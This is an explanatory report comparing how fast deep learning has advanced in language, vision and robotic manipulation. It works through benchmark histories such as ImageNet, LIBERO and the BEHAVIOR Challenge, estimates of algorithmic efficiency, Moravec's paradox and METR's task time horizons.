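# Comparing the pace of deep learning in language, vision and robotics

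## What it means to compare progress in language, vision and robotics

Deep learning is the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. These networks are programs with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which training changes gradually until the outputs are close to what the developers want. Over the past fifteen years, deep learning has transformed computer vision and then language processing, and more recently it has spread to robotics. In robotics, manipulation, which means handling objects with a gripper or hand, is harder than moving from place to place. Fluent chatbots arrived well before robots that could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Whether that gap reflects a difference in pace, and how large a difference, depends on what one measures.

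### What the networks learn from

To build a language model, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to predict each token from those before it. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and the web holds an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other purposes. Further training on chosen examples turns the predictor into a system that answers questions or writes code.

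Vision networks learn from images and video. Traditionally, people label each image ("cat", "truck") and the network learns to produce the label. Captioned images from the web take less work because they already come with text, and they let a network link the contents of a picture to ordinary language. Video also shows change over time, and a network can train on it by predicting what comes next, much as a language model does with text. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so a user can ask it about a photograph.

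Robot networks learn from recorded sensing and movement. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source software library whose data format shows what such a recording typically contains: several camera feeds, rapid readings from the robot's sensors and motors, a written description of the task, the type of robot and the number of frames per second. Many of these recordings are made by a person steering the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. Unlike web text, they exist only because someone set out to record them. They are also specific to one kind of robot body, since the joint angles of one arm do not directly fit an arm with different joints.

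### Training a robot policy

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Engineers traditionally built policies by hand, using separate modules for perception, planning and control, and equations for the arm's geometry and its contact with objects. Cadene and colleagues explain that this approach worked in controlled settings, but that errors built up from module to module and each new setting required more expert labour. A learned policy replaces the separate modules with one neural network.

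Imitation, or behavioural cloning, is the simplest way to train a robot policy. A person teleoperates the robot through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce the person's action in each situation. Training minimises −E[log π_θ(a | o)] over the network's parameters θ, where o is a recorded observation, a is the demonstrator's action, π_θ(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to that action, and E is the average over the recordings. This is next-token prediction with movements in place of words. Imitation can work with little data. Cadene and colleagues report that ACT, a small policy for single tasks, performs well after as few as 50 demonstrations, although users must retrain it whenever the experimental conditions change.

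*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, starts from the known limits of imitation. Errors compound, because a small slip leaves the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too. The policy can also, at best, only match its demonstrators' performance.

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error instead of by demonstration. The robot attempts the task and receives a reward based on the outcome, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to a higher total reward. Many methods also train a second network, the value function, to estimate how much reward the robot can still expect from its present situation. An action counts as good if it leaves the robot better placed than that estimate. On a physical robot every attempt takes time and some attempts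 break things, so developers often begin from demonstrations. Cadene and colleagues point to earlier work in which robots reached near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks after one or two hours of practice, with people stepping in to correct them. Robots have mostly improved only at the task they practised. However, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* that practice on many varied tasks at once also improved performance on tasks left out of the training.

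Many recent robot policies start from a pretrained vision-language model. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term vision-language-action model (VLA) for a network that developers first train on images and text and then extend to output movements. The most capable language and vision-language models train on billions of tokens and images, and the group at Google DeepMind thought robot recordings were unlikely to match that amount soon, so they wrote movements as text. Each action consisted of a shift of the gripper along three axes, a rotation about three axes, the opening of the gripper and a command to stop. They divided each continuous quantity into 256 steps, which turned an action into a string of eight whole numbers, and trained the model to produce that string from a camera image and an instruction. The training data combined web material with demonstrations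 that 13 robots had gathered over 17 months in an office kitchen. The robot could apply its skills to unfamiliar objects and instructions, but Brohan and colleagues add that its physical skills did not go beyond those in the robot data.

Developers now combine these methods. Amin and colleagues first trained a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then ran it on one chosen task, labelled each attempt by its outcome, and sometimes let experts take over to correct mistakes. They trained a value function on all of this data, then retrained the policy with an extra input that marked each action as better or worse than expected. Developers can repeat this cycle of collecting data and retraining.

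This mixed training makes the fields harder to compare, because some apparent progress in robotics may come from advances in language and vision. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) found no published study that rigorously separated the benefit of varied robot data from the benefit of a better underlying vision-language model.

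### What "progress rate" can mean

People who call one field faster than another may be measuring different things. One measure is the benchmark score, which is the share of items in a fixed test that a system gets right, or the error rate, which is the share it gets wrong. Another is task length, the size of job a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A third measure is how much data or computing power it takes to reach a fixed result. A fourth is economic use, measured in revenue, hours of work or machines in service, which depends on price and safety as much as on skill.

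An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that in one year an image classifier goes from 90% to 99% correct, while a robot goes from completing 40% of its attempts at a task to completing 70%. The robot has gained more percentage points, 30 against 9. But the classifier has cut its error rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, while the robot has only halved its own, from 60% to 30%. Now suppose that a customer needs ten correct results in a row and that errors are independent. The classifier's chance of managing this rises from about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power) to about 90%. The robot's rises from roughly 0.01% to 3%, which is still too low to be useful. These figures also leave out the resources used. If the classifier's developers used a hundred times more data to get their nine points and the robot's developers only twice as much, ranking the two by progress relative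 to resources could put the robot ahead again.

Real measurements raise the same difficulty because the fields report different things. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, a meta-analysis of 327 papers, Sartor and Thompson (2024) note that performance measures include the probability a model gives to the next token, accuracy and mean squared error. They chose success rate, the share of attempts that a robot completes, because robotics papers use it most. Robot developers also use measures closer to those of language modelling. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist AI's November 2025 account of its own model, most of the evidence for improvement is a falling error in predicting the next action in a recording, with success rates on real robots as a further check. A lower prediction error does not necessarily bring a proportionate rise in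 completed tasks, since one bad movement at the wrong moment can spoil an otherwise accurate attempt.

A single experiment can yield several rates of progress. On some of their hardest tasks, Amin and colleagues more than doubled throughput (successful completions per unit of time) and roughly halved the failure rate. Halving the failure rate raises the success rate by 5 percentage points if a policy started at 90%, but by 25 points if it started at 50%.

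The level of performance a field has reached at a given date is separate from the rate at which it improves. If error rates in two fields both halve every year, the fields improve equally fast, even if one starts at 40% and the other at 5%, which keeps the first three years behind. Robots are clumsy today while language models write working software, but this is a difference in level, and robotics could be improving more slowly, equally fast or faster. Sartor and Thompson describe performance on robotic tasks as often moderate to poor, yet report that it improves faster than language performance as resources grow (along power laws, curves of steadily diminishing returns). Their rate is improvement per unit of resource, so a field can have a steep curve of this kind and still advance slowly over time if its data arrive slowly.

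Demonstrating a capability once is different from showing that it is reliable in use. A video of a robot folding a shirt shows that the task is possible with that hardware and policy, but gives almost no information about how often the robot fails. Small trials can also mislead, since a robot that fails one attempt in ten still has about a 12% chance of succeeding twenty times in a row. Korniak and colleagues write that generalist policies, meaning single policies for many tasks, often lack the reliability that deployment requires. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), these policies are usually more sensitive to a moved camera or a changed starting position than to new lighting or backgrounds, so a success rate measured on one laboratory bench may not hold if the camera is moved. According to the same paper, benchmarks for these policies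 concentrate on unfamiliar conditions rather than on repeatability, speed or safety, which a factory manager would probably ask about first.

Long unattended runs are better evidence of reliability than short clips. Physical Intelligence ran its policy for 13 hours making espresso and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. The company ran these tests itself, on tasks the policy had been trained for, and they provide little evidence about how reliable a robot would be if it had to switch between tasks.

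### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, the idea that physical skill is harder to build into machines than reasoning, is much older than deep learning. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Narayanan (2026) reproduces the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

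Three years later, Moravec (1991) extended the point to manipulation in *The Universal Robot*. When research groups attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, he recalled, their reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while their robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 his university had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but the best robot available to move the pieces was complex and unreliable.

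His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms. We underrate seeing and moving because everyone can do them. Moravec expected computing power to close the gap, and tentatively predicted a first generation of universal robots, able to manipulate most objects, for the decade from 2000. He also warned that each fashionable method had produced simple showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

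Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, accepts the core of this argument but finds it incomplete, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He therefore adds a second condition. For a skill to be hard to automate, it must be old, and being better at it must have brought a large advantage in survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. He derives testable predictions from this. Abstract mathematics and software engineering should be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons, and tasks on which the best people far outdo the average should tend to be automated early.

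Narayanan, a computer scientist, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would sample tasks of every sort and compare their difficulty for people and for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, and so leave out the thousands that are easy for both (such as measuring the brightness of an image) and the many that are hard for both (such as predicting stock prices). This selection creates an inverse relation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines in the tasks that remain. He also points out that vision was once a standard example of a skill that machines could not master, but their performance at recognising objects rose sharply around 2012 and 2013.

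The selection argument is a good reason to doubt that the paradox is a general law. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that, among tasks people want to automate, manipulation comes later than reasoning. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at outlining objects in photographs only in the 2010s, which is the order Moravec would have expected. But the history of vision also shows that a long delay can end abruptly, and that the evolutionary age of a skill does not determine when machines will match people at it.

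The paradox therefore remains a hypothesis, and a shortage of data could also explain why manipulation lags. Erdil himself expects automation to come earlier where systems can train on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Manipulation has little training data and is also old in evolutionary terms, so its lag alone cannot show which factor matters more. If data are the main obstacle, robot policies should improve steadily as recordings accumulate. If evolution has equipped people with methods that engineers have yet to find, extra recordings should help less, and robots should still need far more practice than a person does.

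The evidence on relative pace comes from benchmark scores and training efficiency over time, task lengths, scaling studies, and experiments on whether advances in language and vision carry over to robots. Data counts, studies of hands and sensors, observation of robots at work, and forecasts help explain why manipulation has lagged and estimate when general-purpose robots might matter to the economy. General-purpose robots are those that could do many physical tasks in varied places without being rebuilt or extensively retrained.

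## Benchmark scores and algorithmic efficiency over time

### Vision

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, provides the clearest record of progress in computer vision. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which none of a program's five guesses was correct. The 2011 winner had an error of 25.8%. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with AlexNet, a deep network trained on graphics processors. Its error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error then fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014, 3.6% in 2015, 3.0% in 2016 and 2.3% in 2017. In the five years after AlexNet, the winning error halved about every 22 months.

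Russakovsky and colleagues estimated in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015) that a practised human labeller had an error rate of about 5.1%. Programs achieved a lower rate that same year. Many of the remaining errors came from ambiguous photographs or faulty labels, so further gains meant little.

Researchers have since turned to video and to questions that require reasoning about an image. MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions about diagrams, charts and photographs, appeared in November 2023, when GPT-4V answered 56% of them correctly. OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025. These questions also require subject knowledge, so some of that gain comes from better language models rather than better vision.

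### Language

Language models are evaluated on so many tests that no single one represents the field. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, therefore combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each language model, which makes language models comparable even if they were evaluated on different tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI gives the leading score as 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, gives 167. The leading score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. Index points have no meaning outside the index, so the series can show that language models are improving faster than before, but not that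 they are improving faster than robots.

Scores on individual hard tests have jumped more abruptly. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best model scored 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Even a language model's score can depend heavily on the software around the model. Astra reached 99.9% on the same day with software that OpenAI had designed to manage its context.

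### Robotics in simulation: LIBERO and its perturbed versions

LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, is the closest thing robotics has to a common test. An arm with a gripper follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a stove, and the simulator checks whether the goal is met. Most papers use four suites of ten tasks each (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 50 demonstrations per task for training. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists published averages of 76.5% for OpenVLA, an open-source VLA from June 2024, and 94.2% for π0, which Physical Intelligence introduced that October. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reported 97.2% in April 2026. The policy Yu and colleagues presented in November 2026 averaged 96.1%, so the leading scores have nearly stopped rising.

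Taken at face value, the error on LIBERO fell from 23.5% to 2.8% in 22 months. It halved about every seven months, three times as fast as the error on ImageNet.

The comparison fails because LIBERO's test tasks are also its training tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. A policy can therefore score well by repeating movements it has memorised. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it grasped at the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, it made almost the same movements as before.

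Zhou and colleagues then built LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) separates the results by type of change. OpenVLA averages 95% and π0 90% when the appearance or wording changes. When the objects' positions or the task changes, both score zero, and π0.5, the successor to π0, averages 11%. OpenVLA still averages 52% across the whole benchmark, so the overall score obscures its failure on those two changes.

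Singh and Kanjilal ran π0.5 on the Object suite and found that it succeeded less often the farther they shifted the target along one axis of the table. It succeeded in 91% of attempts after a shift of 7 cm, 60% after 14 cm, 11% after 28 cm and none after 35 cm, although at 35 cm half of the targets were out of the arm's reach.

The zeros for changed tasks are less certain than those for moved objects. The usual test software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes, so some policies may have received the old instruction but been scored on the new task. Singh and Kanjilal cite an informal rerun in which π0.5 rose from 4% to 26% on changed tasks when given the new instruction. *HarnessPAI* (2026) also found that π0.5 scored 30% with swapped positions and 11% with changed tasks on the Object suite, compared with 17% and 1% on the public leaderboard.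 The corrected figures are still far below the 90% or more that these policies achieve on the original test.

Results on other perturbed versions are more mixed. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) contains 10,030 tasks with changes to seven factors, including the camera, the lighting and the robot's starting position. OpenVLA's score falls from 76.5% to 15.6% on this test, and to 0.8% when the camera moves, according to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026). But *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites a published average of 85.7% for π0.5 on the same test. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which shares some authors with the original LIBERO-PRO, tested 17 policies on eight tasks. The policies succeeded in 64% to 98% of attempts under normal conditions and in 34% to 71% when something had changed before the start. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*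 is also more cautious than the original about the cause, and notes that the odd grasping behaviour does not by itself prove memorisation.

Scores on the hardest changes have risen quickly since LIBERO-PRO appeared. *Video Prediction Policy 2* reported 45% on moved objects and changed tasks in October 2026, and Singh and Kanjilal reported 55% a month later. Their network has 0.21 billion parameters, against 7.5 billion for OpenVLA. They trained it on demonstrations with every object randomly rearranged and gave it an explicit list of object positions. This suggests that the earlier collapse came largely from narrow training data rather than a fixed limit of learned policies. The evidence is limited because Singh and Kanjilal tested their own system, trained it only once, and relied on an object detector that recognises only LIBERO's objects.

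Yu and colleagues also report a LIBERO-PRO score of 45.1%. Their score averages only tests that change appearance and surroundings, and none that move objects or change the task, so it isn't comparable to the 45% in *Video Prediction Policy 2*.

### Long household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests much longer tasks. A simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base does household jobs that range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) defines the Q-score as the fraction of a job's goal conditions that the robot satisfies, averaged over attempts and then over jobs. A robot that puts three of four plates in a cupboard would score 0.75 if each plate were one condition, so a policy can get a respectable Q-score while completing few jobs.

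The first contest, in 2025, had 50 jobs that took people 6.6 minutes on average, with ten attempts at each, according to the winning team's report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). The winners scored 0.260. The runners-up scored 0.251 and completed 22 of the 50 jobs (*Openpi Comet*, 2025). In 2026 the second-placed team scored 0.615 and fully completed 41.2% of attempts (He, Ye and colleagues, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026).

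Between the two years, the organisers doubled the number of jobs to 100, raised the number of houses from three to seven and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. Larchenko and colleagues, who had won in 2025, provide the closest like-for-like comparison. Their learned policy improved from 0.260 to 0.371 on the original 50 jobs despite the tighter limit. It scored 0.392 across all 100 jobs, which implies about 0.41 on the new ones. The new jobs were only slightly easier for this policy, so an easier contest probably explains little of the runner-up's much higher score.

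Some of the improvement did not come from robot learning. On 14 jobs, Larchenko and colleagues gave control to a software agent running GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their own policy. Specialisation also raises scores. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 0.460 for a single model on the contest's public jobs, 0.604 for several models together and 0.641 for a complete system. The developers measured all three themselves. The single-model figure is the most relevant to general-purpose robots.

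The table sets these histories side by side.

| Field | Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | ImageNet (100% minus top-5 error) | 84.7% (2012) | 97.7% (2017) |
| Vision and language | MMMU | 56% (Nov 2023) | 84.2% (Aug 2025) |
| Language | Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (Mar 2023) | 167 (Sep 2026) |
| Language | FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (Jul 2025) | 97.6% (Sep 2026, corrected set) |
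| Language | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Mar 2026) | 62.7% (Sep 2026) |
| Robotics | LIBERO | 76.5% (policy of Jun 2024) | 97.2% (Apr 2026) |
| Robotics | LIBERO-PRO, moved objects and changed tasks | 11% (policy of 2025) | 55% (Nov 2026) |
| Robotics | BEHAVIOR Challenge, Q-score | 0.260 (2025 winner) | 0.615 (2026 runner-up, 100 jobs) |

Robotics does not look slow in this table, though all its results come from simulation. Its scores rise within a year or two of a test's release, much as they do elsewhere, but the jumps on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 are larger than any in robotics.

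### Tests on physical robots

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares policies on physical robots without a fixed set of tasks. It was set up at seven universities that own the same model of robot arm. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and says which did better.

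To turn these preferences into a ranking, RoboArena starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B at 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). Equal abilities give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Because evaluators choose their own tasks, RoboArena adds terms for how hard a group of tasks is, in general and for a particular policy, and estimates these terms and the abilities together from the preferences. In June 2025 it had 612 comparisons of seven policies. The researchers also ran all seven policies on every task, and RoboArena's ranking was closer to the resulting one than the ranking from conventional testing at one site was.

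A ranking of this kind shows which policy is better but doesn't measure how well either one performs. If every policy improved equally, the differences in θ would stay the same.

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard set of tabletop tasks, called Table30, on several types of robot. It records the success rate and a progress score for partly completed tasks. In April 2026, *StarVLA-α* reported better results than π0 and π0.5 on most of the four robot platforms. *RoboDojo* (2026) pairs a physical leaderboard with a simulated one, which covered 30 policies in July 2026. Three expert teleoperators also attempted the simulated tasks under the same time limits. Any task they completed must be possible with the simulated arms that the policies use. All three projects date from 2025 or later, so they cannot show progress over many years.

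### Why robotics has no ImageNet

ImageNet worked because anyone could download the same photographs and compare answers with the same labels. A robot policy cannot be scored against a fixed set of answers, because each movement changes what the robot sees next and a recording cannot show what would have happened if the policy had acted differently. Testing a policy therefore requires running it, either on a physical robot or in a simulator that only approximates one.

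Laboratories also own different robots. Sartor and Thompson describe a field still moving towards standardisation, with widely varying tasks, network designs and robot bodies. Atreya and colleagues say that matching a scene's layout, lighting and background is difficult even when laboratories try, so conventional evaluations stick to a handful of tasks in a few places. The people who choose those tasks have usually built one of the policies under test. They can pick tasks that suit it without meaning to mislead, because a task that every policy fails makes a poor experiment.

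The number of trials is also small, because physical trials are slow and expensive. Yu and colleagues had a two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a socket. From the usual starting position, their largest model succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and a much smaller one in 4 of 10.

If a policy succeeds in nine of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate p runs from about 55.5% to 99.7%, assuming that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. At the lower limit, the chance of at least nine successes, 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰, is 2.5%. At the upper limit, the chance of nine or fewer successes, 1 − p¹⁰, is also 2.5%. A policy at the lower limit would fail in almost half of its attempts, compared with about three in a thousand at the upper limit.

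The comparison between the two models is also less conclusive than it looks. If they were equally good, a gap this wide would appear about 6% of the time, given 13 successes in the 20 attempts overall. Measuring a 90% success rate to within 3 percentage points takes roughly 385 attempts. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs are enough to measure the same rate to within about 0.3 points. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip, the larger model succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the smaller one in 5, which narrowed the gap from 50 percentage points to 20.

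### Algorithmic efficiency

A rising score can come from more computing power or more data as well as from better methods. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are meant to isolate the effect of methods by comparing how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed result in different years. If the requirement halves every T months, after t months it is C(t) = C(0) · 2^(−t/T), where C(0) is the computing power needed at the start.

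Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the arithmetic operations needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. The number fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip performance, would have given an 11-fold improvement.

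Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to many ImageNet results and divided the improvement between computing power, data and algorithms. They estimate that better algorithms contributed about as much as greater computing power, and that the computing power needed for a given result halves every nine months. The nine-month figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, that rate would multiply efficiency by about 650, far more than the factor of 44 that Hernandez and Brown measured. This may be because AlexNet's accuracy soon became easy to reach, and later methods may save more computing power at higher accuracies.

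*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year in language, compared with 2.5 in vision. The intervals overlap so much that these studies give no reason to think methods improved faster in either field. Much of the visible lead of language models over the past few years must therefore come from other things, such as the amount of money and text developers put into them.

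It is unclear whether anyone has made a comparable estimate for robotics, and the literature offers little data for one. The estimate would require many policies from different years that reach the same success rate on the same task, along with the computing power used to train each. Of the 327 papers Sartor and Thompson reviewed in 2024, only one varied computing power in a way they could analyse. The BEHAVIOR Challenge could help if the organisers kept the same tasks for several years and entrants published how much computing power they used for training, as He et al. did for their 2026 policy, reporting about 7,100 GPU-hours for the main training run. Pretraining complicates the count because a robot policy built on a vision-language model also benefits from the computing power someone else used to train that model on images and text.

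### Saturation, revised tests and selection

Benchmark scores flatten near 100% whether or not progress has slowed. The ImageNet contest ended with an error rate of 2.3%, but computer vision kept advancing on problems the contest did not test. Scores on LIBERO are now also near 100%, so a policy that scores 97% may be no better than one that scores 94%, or it may be far better in ways that LIBERO does not test.

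Benchmark revisions also make scores harder to compare over time. Epoch AI's June 2026 update of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of all problems and left 43 of the original 50 in Tier 4. The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from slightly different tests, although the revision cannot explain most of a jump that large. In robotics, where score changes are typically smaller, the effect of a revision is easier to mistake for progress. On LIBERO-PRO, a corrected instruction alone moved π0.5's score on changed tasks by 22 points, more than the improvement reported for many new policies.

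The choice of tests also affects how fast a field appears to move. Researchers want a test that current systems fail but the next few might pass, because a test that is too easy or too hard doesn't help them compare methods. Scores on a new test therefore tend to start low and become high within a few years, in any field. Narayanan objects to Moravec's paradox on similar grounds, arguing that researchers study an unrepresentative selection of tasks. The household jobs in BEHAVIOR, for instance, all had to be possible in a simulator with two simple grippers so that the organisers could record 200 demonstrations of each. A random sample of what people do with their hands at home would include sewing on a button and changing a baby's nappy, and scores on such a sample would probably rise much more slowly.

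## Task length as a common measure across fields

Task length could be a common scale for many kinds of work, unlike scores on separate tests. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has developed a method for measuring task length.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering and machine-learning research. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

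METR first had people attempt most of the tasks against the clock. They were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers then ran each language model about eight times on every task and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a curve for each model:

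p = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here t is the length of the task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and h and β are the fitted values. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, so h is its 50% time horizon. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by e^−β, so a larger slope β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer.

The average slope on METR's tasks is about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 65% chance of completing a half-hour task, 35% for a two-hour task and 14% for an eight-hour task. It has an 80% chance on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

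The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR keeps up to date, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

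### Estimating horizons from published scores

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks. It used published scores and almost no new experiments, so the method needed some changes.

Many of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. METR therefore added a chance level c for each question, equal to 1/n for n answers and zero for open questions. The standard way to write such a curve is p = c + (1 − c) · σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)), so that the probability of success p falls towards c instead of zero as tasks get longer.

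Where scores existed for single tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups of tasks, the researchers chose the horizon h and slope β that made those scores most likely. Often only one overall percentage was available, which is not enough to determine both h and β. In those cases they assumed a slope of 0.6 and chose the horizon at which the average predicted success matched the published score.

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions take a person 10 minutes and the other half 40, and that guessing doesn't help. A score of 50% then implies a horizon of 20 minutes, and 63% implies 40 minutes. Near the top of a benchmark, a few extra correct answers can double the estimate. Here, a score of 90% implies about five hours and 95% about twelve, although no question takes longer than 40 minutes.

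METR checked the shortcut on its own software tasks, and the results were within a factor of two of the full method's. The human times are another source of error. For the MATH benchmark, one of the researchers timed himself on 28 questions, and for competitive programming he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews.

### What METR found in 2025

Horizons for software, competition mathematics and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's original software tasks were therefore typical of this group.

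Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer through its screen or a web browser, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. On OSWorld, the main test of this kind, more than 75% of the failures that its developers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. Inaccurate clicking may not fully explain the short horizons, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure.

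METR's only measurements of a machine acting in the physical world are of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Its horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR estimated the horizon from the average distance between disengagements (moments when the driver has to take over), using a website that collects drivers' reports, rather than by fitting a logistic curve. The researchers converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

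If failures occur at a constant rate, averaging one every k minutes, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance is one half when t = k · ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements therefore has a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon.

The Tesla trend is weak evidence about physical machines in general. Drivers may switch the software on only where they expect it to work well. METR thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the necessary data. The driving figures also come from ordinary roads, while all the others come from benchmarks, and this could explain some of the difference in pace, rather than the fact that driving is physical.

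For video understanding, METR concluded that a horizon may not be a suitable measure. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which means little. METR suspected that irrelevant footage might be hiding a real effect of length, so it ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini, on 3,000 questions with known lengths of relevant footage. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. A question about a long video seems to need no more steps of reasoning than a question about a short one.

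### The software series since 2025

METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole series, but only 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, lowering some recent horizons by up to 20%. Later estimates of the recent doubling time, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, are closer to four months.

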